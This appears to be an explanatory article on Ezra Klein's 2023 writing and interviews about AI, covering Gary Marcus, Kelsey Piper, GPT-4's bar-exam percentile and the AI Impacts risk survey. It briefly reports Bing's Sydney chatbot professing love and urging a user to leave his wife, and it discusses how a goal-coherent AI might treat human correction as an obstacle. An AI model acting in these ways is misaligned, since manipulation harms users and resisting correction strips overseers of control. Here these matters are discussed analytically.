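# Ezra Klein's podcast and columns on artificial intelligence in 2023

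## Who Ezra Klein is and how he came to write about AI

Ezra Klein (born 1984) is an American liberal journalist who writes an opinion column for The New York Times and hosts its interview podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*. He began as a blogger in the mid-2000s, and in 2011 he founded Wonkblog, a policy blog at The Washington Post. In 2014 he left to start Vox, an explanatory news site, with Melissa Bell and Matthew Yglesias. He joined the Times in 2021. For most of that career he wrote about American domestic policy and the political institutions that make or block it. In 2023 he also published about a dozen columns and podcast episodes on artificial intelligence, arguing that it could change society faster than society can adapt and that its dangers deserve political attention.

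The pieces followed the release of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the San Francisco company OpenAI, on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies had improved such models mostly by scaling, which means using more data, more computing power and larger networks. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, came out on 14 March 2023. OpenAI and some of its rivals were aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Two technical problems were obstacles to doing this safely. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Interpretability is the problem of explaining why a system produced a given output by examining its inner workings.

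Two groups had worried about AI for years, and they did not get along. The AI safety community fears losing control of advanced AI, and many of its members talk of existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The AI ethics community cares mainly about present harms such as bias, surveillance and false information. In 2023, Klein said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the ethics side sees talk of superintelligence as hype that steers money to a few companies, while the safety side thinks biased algorithms matter little compared with everyone dying. Much of the safety side's early money came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training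 systems more powerful than GPT-4. This pause letter brought the argument to a much larger public.

### The 2023 pieces

- 6 January: The Ezra Klein Show's *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution* (2023), an interview with Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI systems.
- 26 February: Klein's *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* (2023), a column on the business models behind AI.
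- 12 March: Klein's *This Changes Everything* (2023), a column on the speed of change and the people building AI.
- 19 March: *My View on A.I.*, a podcast commentary without a guest.
- 21 March: an interview with the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, *Freaked Out? We Really Can Prepare for A.I.* in the podcast feed and *A.I. is about to get much weirder. Here's what to watch for* (2023) in the Times.
- 7 April: The New York Times' *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (2023), answers to listeners' questions.
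- April: an interview with Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- April: *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them*, a column on regulation.
- May: an interview with Erik Davis, a historian of Californian counterculture.
- May: Klein's *Beyond the 'Matrix' Theory of the Mind*, a column on why technologies that ought to help people think so often hurt.
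- July: an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.
- November and December: pieces on the crisis at OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, only for him to return within days.

Klein's columns are better evidence of what he thinks than his interviews are. Introducing The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021), he called each show a small exercise in "worldview diversification", the practice of keeping several pictures of the future in mind at once. He added that he tries to avoid choosing between them on the podcast. In a column, he has to choose. His sympathetic interview with Marcus therefore shows that he thought the sceptical case worth hearing, but it is weak evidence of whether he accepted it.

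### From sceptic to believer?

Klein had publicly expressed most of his 2023 beliefs about AI two years earlier, though his views do seem to have shifted somewhat. In January 2023 he hosted a sceptical guest on his podcast, and nine weeks later, in March, he published a column called *This Changes Everything*. In it he admitted that he had often thought AI researchers were nuts.

Klein gave his fullest early statement on AI in a long interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which Wiblin and Harris (2021) published as *Ezra Klein on aligning journalism, politics, and what matters most* on 20 March 2021, a few weeks after Klein's first work for the Times appeared. Klein said that AI would matter more over the next 10 to 15 years than marginal changes in taxation. He said Washington was barely equipped to think about it, since no committee in Congress focused mainly on AI and the big think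 tanks had no large programmes on it. Wiblin asked whether people might look back in 20 years and see that politics had been absorbed in Donald Trump while machines were about to take over most jobs. Klein agreed, and said he worried about "missing the thread of our own era".

That exchange seems to be the origin of a prediction now attributed to Klein. When 80,000 Hours invited him back in 2023, its announcement, *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI and what DC could do about it*, credited him with having flagged AI in 2021 as a topic that Washington would regret neglecting. The word "regret" comes from the announcement. In the 2021 interview, Klein had agreed with a worry his host raised about jobs. He also said that existential AI risk got too much coverage compared with what AI might do over the next 20 years. He thought it got the coverage because it was such a good story, like reading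 the news reports that come before the *Terminator* films. He did not know, he said, whether a columnist with limited space should pick AI, gene editing, cell-based meat or antibiotic resistance.

His podcast guests that year also suggest he was interested in AI but undecided. He interviewed Altman and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said that most fears about AI are really fears about capitalism. Klein opened his February 2023 column with that remark. When Wiblin brought up Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* in the March 2021 interview, Klein replied that everyone he trusted had recommended it and he still had to read it. Christian was on the show by 4 June. *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show*, a notice from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, quotes Klein calling the book the best he had read on AI's key technical and moral questions.

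The October 2021 episode with Holden Karnofsky shows most clearly how Klein's view later changed. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the effective altruism movement, argued that this might be the most important century in human history, with a future wildly unlike the past. Klein told listeners of his New York Times podcast that he did not know whether the wilder predictions were right, and that on some level he had "a lot of trouble believing it". Seventeen months later he wrote in his column that he no longer thought anyone could picture the world 10 or 20 years out. His estimate of the pace of change had shifted, but he had already been interested in AI, respected the people who worried about it and complained that politics ignored it.

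At the end of 2023, Klein did not share all of the AI safety community's fears. According to The New York Times summary of the April listener episode, he was less worried about rogue AI systems than about the incentives of the companies and countries building them. He also had mixed feelings about a pause and doubted that AI would make economic productivity soar. Later in the year, he told 80,000 Hours that he was not yet convinced the next generation of language models would be a big jump. In *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I.* (2025), an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*, he said he takes existential risk seriously but does not believe in a "fast takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that nobody has time to respond.

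Klein had doubts about AI in 2021. In a later column, which asator quotes in the German-language newsletter post *Ezra Klein und sein KI-Moment*, he wrote that he had never doubted AI's "eventual possibilities". That may be true if "eventual" means far enough in the future, but what he said in 2021 is better evidence than his later recollection because he said it before he knew how things would turn out.

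### How the subject reached him

Effective altruism is the best documented route by which Klein came to write about AI, because he has described it himself. He opened the Karnofsky episode by saying that the movement had strongly influenced him for five or six years and that he gave much of his money through GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded. He told 80,000 Hours that he asks effective altruists what they think is important, checks whether he is covering it, and, if he isn't, asks himself whether he has a good excuse. He had no real critique of longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions now, and wanted to be its "ally" in public debate. By 2023 he was speaking of "my AI risk friends".

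This does not quite mean that effective altruism led Klein to write about AI. The cause he pressed hardest in 2021 was animal suffering, and he wanted public money for research on cell-based meat. He also criticized the movement's habits, including false precision. The philosopher Toby Ord had published a table of his best guesses at the odds of various catastrophes, and Klein objected that a figure such as 1 in 30 is far more persuasive than the words "a low but real chance", though it is based on no more data. The objection applies with some force to his own March 2023 column, which emphasized a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

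Klein's second route to the subject was Future Perfect, a section of Vox that he helped create to cover the world by effective altruism's ranking of what matters. He worked with the Rockefeller Foundation on the seed funding. He argued that newspapers neglect some subjects because editors favor those they already cover, which have committees, lobbyists, think tanks and specialist reporters devoted to them. In his view, telling editors that their priorities are wrong achieves nothing, but new institutions can change those priorities by succeeding and forcing competitors to react.

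Piper reported on AI risk for Future Perfect, a Vox section that Klein helped to create, and he later brought her to the Times' audience as a guest on The Ezra Klein Show in March 2023. The notes to that episode list her Vox article "The Case for Taking A.I. Seriously as a Threat to Humanity". Some people hoped Future Perfect would have much more influence, and 80,000 Hours, in its notes to an interview with Piper, wondered whether "Existential risk" might one day sit beside "Sports" and "Business" in the line-up of major news outlets. Whether Future Perfect had any effect on editors at the Times is a guess. Klein claimed only "some of this effect" for it on journalism generally.

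Klein's third route to the subject was his move to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018. He wrote in the March column that he had tried ever since to spend time regularly with people working on AI. In *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, the environmental writer Bill McKibben counted Klein's resulting reporting among the most dedicated on AI.

Product releases gave Klein occasions to cover AI. The notes to the Marcus episode begin with ChatGPT, and those to the Piper episode begin with GPT-4. However, *This Changes Everything* appeared two days before GPT-4's public release, so that release cannot have prompted it. Listeners also pushed for the subject. The New York Times reported that when the show asked for questions that spring, AI overwhelmed every other subject, although normally no single topic dominates.

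Klein also drew on the work of a colleague, the conservative Times columnist Ross Douthat. In the March column he borrowed Douthat's image of AI development as an act of summoning, and the Piper episode's notes list Douthat's "The Return of the Magicians". Kevin Roose's influence is less clear. In February 2023 Roose, a technology columnist on the news side, spent two hours talking with the chatbot that Microsoft had added to its Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The exchange became one of the most discussed AI stories of the year. Klein found it less eerie than many readers did, because Roose had been looking for strange behavior and got it. The exchange probably did more to prepare Klein's audience than to change his mind, but that is an inference.

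### The columnist and the newspaper

Klein discussed AI as an Opinion columnist, not on behalf of the Times. The newspaper's reporters and editors cover events, columnists and guest writers in the Opinion section argue under their own names, and the editorial board speaks for the institution in unsigned editorials. Klein told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that he had chosen to step out of management, and that he could not say how the Times as a whole might cover important issues better.

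The Opinion section also published differing views on AI. In a March 2023 newsletter, The New York Times (2023) said the section "curates a wide range of views". On 8 March the section ran *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), a sceptical guest essay by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, two linguists and a technology company's director of artificial intelligence. Klein's column followed four days later. On 24 March the historian Yuval Noah Harari, with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, warned in a much more alarmed essay that AI could "hack the foundations of our civilization". Thomas Friedman, another columnist, called the technology "Promethean" and, as McKibben noted with some impatience, said it could be a tool or a weapon. The newsroom was also producing a five-part newsletter series on AI, which ended on 31 March with The New York Times' *What's the Future for A.I.?* (2023).

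That month's pieces show that the Times gave prominent space to the argument for AI risk, in the same weeks as a sceptical one, but not that this mainstream liberal newspaper had been persuaded by it. To show that its coverage had shifted, someone would have to count articles on AI risk from before and after ChatGPT, keep news and opinion separate, and allow for the volume of AI news in 2023. Klein's theory of journalism suggests a modest explanation. He said in 2021 that controversy draws coverage, and AI had lacked the organised interests that generate it. After November 2022, AI had a famous product, rival companies and a public quarrel.

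## What the expert interviews argued: Gary Marcus and Kelsey Piper

Klein interviewed Gary Marcus and Kelsey Piper separately in early 2023. Marcus thought companies were building the wrong kind of AI, while Piper had reported on people who feared what would happen if the companies succeeded. Because the two didn't respond to each other, listeners had to work out where they disagreed.

An interview is good evidence of how the steps of an argument support each other and how the guest responds when a weak one is challenged, but poor evidence of whether the argument is true. Klein could test Marcus for consistency, but he could not test a language model on air. Judging which guest was right requires looking at what the models did later.

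### Marcus's case against language models

Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, has founded several AI companies and wants AI to succeed. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and Ernest Davis proposed a way to achieve that, starting from a different understanding of intelligence. The Ezra Klein Show presented him as a critic of the field's direction who saw "a better way forward".

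Marcus's argument began with how ChatGPT writes. In the transcript extracts in MindBlog's *A skeptical take on the AI revolution* (2023), he called the underlying system "the king of pastiche". He said it takes a sequence such as A followed by B, finds something that resembles each, and puts them together. He thought this explained both the clever poems and the mistakes, because the system does not fully understand what connects A to B.

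Marcus argued that language models lack an internal model of the world. He said he was building a model of Klein as they talked and updating it as he learned more, while a language model has pieces of text and does not know what they mean. He had said much the same fourteen months earlier about GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he distinguished bottom-up knowledge, which comes from correlations in raw data, from top-down knowledge of what exists in the world and what it can plausibly do, and he said GPT-3 was very good at the bottom-up kind.

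If the errors come from a missing world model, Marcus argued, then more data and bigger networks will better imitate how language sounds without supplying that model. He granted that some abilities improve with size, but he did not think truthfulness and reliability were among them. He called it "mysticism" to expect general intelligence from larger versions of the same systems. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with other methods, such as programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. "No single AI approach will ever be enough on its own", he wrote in an essay that he discussed with Hendrix in *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*.

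Marcus told Klein that the models were basically autocomplete, but OpenAI was already doing more than training them to predict text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained GPT-4 to predict the next piece of a document and then adjusted it using human feedback. The adjustment improved its scores for factual accuracy but barely changed its exam results, which seem to have come from the prediction stage. Marcus could still be right that increasing a model's size alone does little to make it more truthful, but the companies were also using other methods.

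Marcus's argument ended with politics. He called ChatGPT's release AI's "Jurassic Park moment", because such systems have "literally no mechanisms for checking the truth of what they say". He argued that a reader might catch one fake news story with invented sources and data, but nobody can keep up with ten thousand. He said Russian trolls had spent something like $1 million a month during the 2016 election, and that they could now buy their own version of GPT-3 for less than $500,000 and produce false text without limit. He also expected damage to honest publishers, because if every answer reads like an encyclopedia entry, people may believe all of it or give up and believe none.

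The cost comparison is rough. The first figure is monthly spending, while the second is the one-time price of acquiring a model and excludes the cost of running it and getting its output in front of voters. The comparison does support the claim that propaganda had become cheap to write, but it isn't evidence of whether more propaganda changes more minds.

### Klein's challenge and the bullshit argument

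Klein's best question was whether people are kings of pastiche too. He said he does not really understand the Buddhist concept of emptiness, so if someone asked him about it, he would give an average of what he had read and heard, in his own words. Marcus replied that averaging differs from pastiche, and that for many subjects, though not all, people have an internal model of something in the world.

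That "not all" is a sizable concession. If people can talk passably about things they know only from other people's sentences, then recombining sentences gets a speaker further than Marcus's description suggests. His case then depends on the claim that a language model has no internal model of anything. That is a question for interpretability research, since nobody can settle it by observing that the model's prose is derivative.

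Klein also asked Marcus about Sam Altman's remark that a person is "energy flowing through a neural network". Marcus accepted this in a loose sense, but said that a brain has something like 150 areas, which evolution and the genome have carefully structured, while OpenAI's networks have little structure by comparison. This is a good reason to doubt that brains and language models work in the same way, but a weaker reason to think that a less structured network cannot learn how the world works.

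Klein drew his own sceptical argument from *On Bullshit*, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters, who speak without regard for the truth, from liars, who know the truth and avoid it. He compared bullshit to a counterfeit, whose fault lies in how it was made, even if it is an exact copy. Klein feared that ChatGPT would "drive the cost of bullshit to zero" without making accurate knowledge any easier to produce.

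More accurate models would affect these two worries differently. On Frankfurt's definition, a statement can be accurate and still be bullshit, so a model that made fewer mistakes might still produce bullshit. Klein's concern about cost does depend on accuracy, because the imbalance that bothered him would shrink if the same models also made reliable knowledge cheap to produce.

### The Piper episode

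In *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* (2022), published two days before ChatGPT was released, Piper recalled that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI more profound than electricity or fire. People were sceptical of the remark in 2018, but she thought it looked "more and more prescient". She wrote that AI translation was close to removing language barriers between the internet's most widely spoken languages, and that text generators could write essays as well as a typical undergraduate. Marcus would have attributed such an essay to imitation, but Piper saw it as an ability that computers had recently gained and a hint of what they might gain next.

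Piper and Klein spoke a week after the release of GPT-4. The Ezra Klein Show's published summary lists the questions they discussed but includes only one of Piper's answers, which was that she had become more optimistic that year that regulators could be "on the ball" with AI. The questions are still worth covering in order, because much of the argument about AI risk depends on them.

They discussed whether AI systems have coherent goals, and whether that matters. A share-trading program can lose its owner's money by pursuing a badly chosen target, even though it has no desires. On that view, alignment is a problem for any system that pursues a target effectively, whatever happens inside it. This includes language models, even if it can seem confused to speak of what they want when companies train them to predict text. Coherence matters more for predicting what kind of accident a system might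 cause. A system with a loose set of habits will probably fail in scattered ways, while one that pursues the same aim in every situation might operate as if human correction were an obstacle.

This bears on another of their questions, whether the coming disasters would be small enough to learn from or "truly catastrophic". Countries have made many technologies safer by investigating accidents and then changing the rules. That works if people survive the early failures and the later ones resemble them. Most arguments for existential risk from AI assume that at some point one of these conditions will not hold. Marcus's flood of false news is the smaller sort of disaster, harmful but visible, and repeated often enough for a government to respond.

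Klein and Piper also talked about building "social technology" fast enough to withstand malicious uses of AI. The obvious candidates are laws, institutions and public habits, which all take time to develop. Slowing AI down would allow more time, and the show's reading list included an essay by Katja Grace in favour of considering a slowdown. The usual objection is that China would catch up if American companies slowed down. The strength of that objection depends on how far behind China is, and on whether Chinese companies would also slow down if American ones stopped setting the pace. Piper's optimism about regulators matters here because a slowdown helps little unless someone uses the extra time.

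### GPT-4's exam scores

The Ezra Klein Show cited GPT-4's exam results to show how fast AI was improving. GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam, up from about the 10th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and the 88th on the LSAT, the law school admission test, up from the 40th. These figures match what OpenAI reported. GPT-4 also scored 77 percent on an advanced sommelier theory test, a mark the show misread as doing better than 77 percent of test takers. OpenAI gave no percentile for that test.

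The bar exam figure was the most famous of these, and it is probably too high. OpenAI did not explain how it had arrived at the 90th percentile, and the body that writes the Uniform Bar Exam does not publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, came close to OpenAI's number by using a chart from the February sitting of the similar Illinois exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they are an easy group to beat. Against other groups GPT-4 did worse, especially on the essays:

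| People compared with GPT-4 | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February takers, mostly repeating the exam | about 90th | about 69th |
| July takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th to 48th | about 15th |

The researchers who first ran the test reject this conclusion, as VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported. The disagreement is mainly about which people to compare GPT-4 with. Martínez reproduced its multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. First-time test takers seem the fairest comparison group for most purposes.

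Klein was using the scores to show the pace of progress, and Martínez's estimates still support that point. Martínez used the same method to put GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, so GPT-4 gained about 60 percentile points, where OpenAI had reported 80. But the estimates do not support the idea that GPT-4 could outdo nine in ten aspiring lawyers. OpenAI had also published weaker results, which the episode summary left out. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination or on two high-school English exams, and its rating in competitive programming was below the 5th percentile.

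### How the two arguments have fared

Marcus and Piper agreed on more than their reputations suggest. Both thought the AI systems of the time were unreliable, and OpenAI itself warned that GPT-4 "hallucinates" facts and makes reasoning errors. Both also thought the companies were moving too fast for everyone else, Marcus because of what they had already released and Piper because of what they might build.

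People inside the companies now say this too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and said that the leading AI companies were not "acting responsibly". Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, reported the resignation while rejecting the idea that AI will exterminate humanity. One departing employee proves little about an industry, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2", which sets out what he thinks AI legislation must include, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197*. Klein and Piper were discussing slowing down in March 2023, and the head of a leading company now argues about it in public.

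The two guests disagreed about whether scaling leads to general intelligence. Marcus denied that it does, while Piper took seriously the possibility that the companies would get there, or close enough to be dangerous. The most striking evidence since then comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude and written it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it ran to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

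This is hard to reconcile with pastiche, at least if pastiche is supposed to limit what a system can do. Claude had no existing proof to copy. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reported the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's observation that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If that counts as recombination, then recombination is enough to settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and Klein's question about whether people do anything else looks better than it did in 2023.

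In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He gave several reasons of uneven quality. He stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months. That is true of this proof, but OpenAI had released several hundred mathematical results in October, and Torres says most of them came from a single prompt. Marcus also complained that the proof was about 250,000 pages long. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines.

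His point about Lean is much better. Lean and its library of formal mathematics, which people built over years, are symbolic tools of the kind Marcus had wanted to join to neural networks. Readers can trust the proof because Lean checked it, not because Claude writes fluently. Marcus argued that medicine and business have no such checker, so success in mathematics may not carry over. Still, a checker can only reject bad steps, and a language model did much of the work of finding good ones here.

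Klein's fear about how hard it is to establish the truth needs a similar adjustment. In mathematics, AI has made true statements easier to produce and check. Torres recounted that on the day of Alpöge's release, Alessandro Masullo's attempt at the hypothesis also appeared online, written by hand and 940 pages long. With help from AI, readers pointed out problems in it within hours. News stories have no equivalent of Lean, so the imbalance Klein described is more likely to last in news.

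None of this measures how often a chatbot gets an ordinary fact wrong. Marcus still judges current AI not trustworthy enough for many applications, but he gives no error rate. To test his 2023 claim about truthfulness, researchers would have to ask successive models the same everyday questions and count the mistakes. Testing his prediction about misinformation would require studying what people believe after they have read a lot of machine-written falsehood. The low cost of producing false text is a reason to worry that this prediction is right, but it does not prove it.

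Later events do not cleanly test Marcus's claim about scaling. He said that bigger versions of the same systems would not become generally intelligent, but the companies changed the systems as well as enlarging them. World Science Festival advertised one of his later public conversations, *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, with the claim that the field is quietly abandoning the "just scale it" hypothesis. That is publicity, but if it is roughly right, Marcus may have been right on a narrow point about method. Piper's concern has held up better over the last three years because it never depended on the method. She thought governments needed to prepare if AI systems were going to become much more capable by any route.

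Klein has since returned to the dispute with guests whose views are further apart than Marcus's and Piper's. In October 2025 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety research, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. A year later, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), Klein talked to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that societies can handle it in familiar ways. Unlike Marcus's scepticism, Narayanan's can hold even if AI becomes very capable, because he and Sayash Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

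## The survey and first-hand reporting behind "This Changes Everything"

On 12 March 2023, between the Marcus and Piper interviews, Klein made his own case in the column *This Changes Everything*. It drew on evidence his guests had not given him: a survey of AI researchers and the conversations he had been having in the Bay Area since 2018.

Klein began by granting that tomorrow is almost always like today, but he thought this would stop being true over the next 10 or 20 years because AI was improving so fast. His source for the speed was Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center. Christiano had written in 2022 that the step from AI having a "large impact on the world" to an "unrecognizably transformed world" was "more likely to be years than decades", with a real chance that it would take only months.

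Klein then turned to how poorly people understand these systems. The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn had pointed out that a printout of everything a network does between input and output would run to billions of arithmetic operations, an explanation nobody could understand. Some of the people building these systems also feared them but could not easily stop. Companies were racing each other and the United States was racing China, so anyone who slowed down expected a rival to speed up. Klein quoted Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, who joked that people in the field are "arrogant enough to think that we might build a god-machine" but think it delusional to expect many people to agree to slow down. He concluded that society must either adapt faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow AI development, and that even doing both might not be enough.

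Klein's argument depends mostly on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, people have time to study systems they do not understand and to bargain with their rivals. Klein acknowledged this in July 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that auditing AI systems makes a lot of sense if progress is gradual, but that there are few good policies if it is not. In the column, he allowed that developers might hit a wall, but asked what happens if they don't. That possibility is a good reason to prepare, though it leaves open how likely rapid progress is.

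### Covid, crypto and demons

Klein compared the moment to early 2020, when lockdowns were plainly coming but anyone who told their family to stock up on toilet paper sounded crazy. The comparison works well for institutions, which deliberate at their own pace however fast a problem grows. It is weaker as a forecast, because epidemiologists in March 2020 could count infections and look at what had already happened in Wuhan and northern Italy. No country has gone through advanced AI first, and nobody knows how much social upheaval to expect from a given rise in AI test scores.

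Klein raised an objection to his own argument by comparing AI with cryptocurrency. The people closest to crypto's code had believed most fervently in claims that never made much sense, so perhaps AI developers had lost perspective too. He replied that the future imagined for crypto was unlikely and had yet to gain traction, while AI already did remarkable things. His examples included a DeepMind system that had predicted the structures of tens of thousands of proteins, and a woman who left her boyfriend within two months of downloading Replika, a companion chatbot. These examples answer the charge that AI is useless, but not the charge that closeness to the technology distorts judgement, because developers can be right that their product works and still be wrong about the odds that it kills everyone.

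Douthat's image of summoning demons is the most memorable of the three and probably the least helpful. It does reflect the fact that developers train a network and then find out what it can do. But a demon has purposes of its own, so the image implies that AI systems have coherent goals, and whether they do was one of the open questions Klein discussed with Piper nine days later.

### The 10 percent figure

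The column's only statistic came from a survey that Grace had led. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that her research group, AI Impacts, contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Between June and August 2022 the group received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 percent. To keep the questionnaire short, it gave many questions to random subsets of respondents, and only 162 people answered the one Klein quoted.

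Respondents to that question estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10 percent. Another 149 people got a broader version, with "future AI advances" in place of the words about control, and their median answer was 5 percent.

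These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Grace (2022) called the higher figure "weirdly more" than the lower one. AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be noise, since different people had answered the two questions, or could come from the representativeness heuristic, which leads people to find a specific story more probable than the general claim that contains it.

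The next survey makes noise a less likely explanation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated both questions with far more people in October 2023 and got the same medians:

| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 answers, median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 answers, median 5%, mean 16.2% |
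| Human inability to control AI | 162 answers, median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 answers, median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | 655 answers, median 5%, mean 14.4% |

In 2023 the means for the first two questions were 3.2 points apart. Based on the published standard deviations, that is about 2.7 standard errors, a gap that would rarely occur by chance. Mentioning loss of control probably made people give higher numbers.

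Klein quoted one survey question accurately but did not mention the other, which had a lower median. He then asked whether readers would work on a technology that they thought had "a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity". That wording omits half of the question he quoted, which also covered humanity surviving but permanently losing its power. He also left out the respondents' hopes. When AI Impacts asked about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, the average respondent gave 24 percent to "extremely good" outcomes and 14 percent to "extremely bad" ones, and a quarter of respondents put the extremely bad ones at zero. Part of the answer to Klein's puzzle is that many AI researchers think the risk is far below 10 percent, and others may think the benefits justify it.

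Klein also did not mention in the text of the column that the researcher behind the joke about slowing down had run the survey, so a reader could easily have taken them for two independent sources. The figure was widely cited that year. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of the survey, and five of them are Times pieces from 2023, including Klein's column and his interview with Piper. All five go back to the same few hundred questionnaires, though together they may look like a growing body of evidence.

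### Who answered

Only a random subset of the researchers saw the question, so the 162 answers don't mean that fewer than 4 percent of the 4,271 researchers responded to the survey. The small subset makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it. The 83 percent who never responded are a bigger problem because they chose not to, which could bias the result.

Suppose the organisers invite 900 researchers, of whom 300 would put the risk at 10 percent or more and 600 would put it lower. If the first group is only twice as likely to respond as the second, with a quarter responding rather than an eighth, 75 answers come in from each. The response rate is then 17 percent, as in 2022, and the median is at the 10 percent line, although only a third of the people invited think the risk is that high.

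Grace thinks nothing like this happened. Her *FAQ* for AI Impacts, published in October 2025, relies mostly on the 2023 survey. The invitation described the survey's subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95 percent of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to take part and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the result. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 percent among people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

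That makes it very unlikely that committed worriers produced the 5 percent figure. But these respondents had, by their own account, barely considered the subject, so a number they came up with on the spot is weak evidence of how large the danger is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that many of the AI experts it surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but had met few of the core ideas of AI safety.

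How people are recruited can greatly affect survey results when they know the subject beforehand. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the broader question. Their median answer before the event was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers. The wording and date also differed, but the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

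### What later surveys add

The 2023 survey was much better than the one Klein had. Grace and colleagues wrote to authors from six leading AI publications and conferences, offered them $50 each and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey just over a year earlier. Over the same period, the average probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent. The responses also supported Klein's point about ignorance, since only 20 percent of respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

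None of this shows that the respondents are good forecasters, and their answers were inconsistent. They gave 2047 when asked about all tasks but 2116 when asked about all occupations, which ought to be nearly the same thing. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared the results with a 2022 study that asked for the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median answer in that study was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. In related work, college graduates' estimates of the risk varied by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question.

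The sharpest criticism of these surveys comes from O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), researchers in science and technology studies at University College London. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argues that an organisation focused on existential risk treated AI researchers as oracles, and that demanding a probability hides how uncertain they are and what else they care about. In the summer of 2024, they asked 4,260 researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. About 5 percent named hype. This fits the AI ethics community's complaint about talk of superintelligence.

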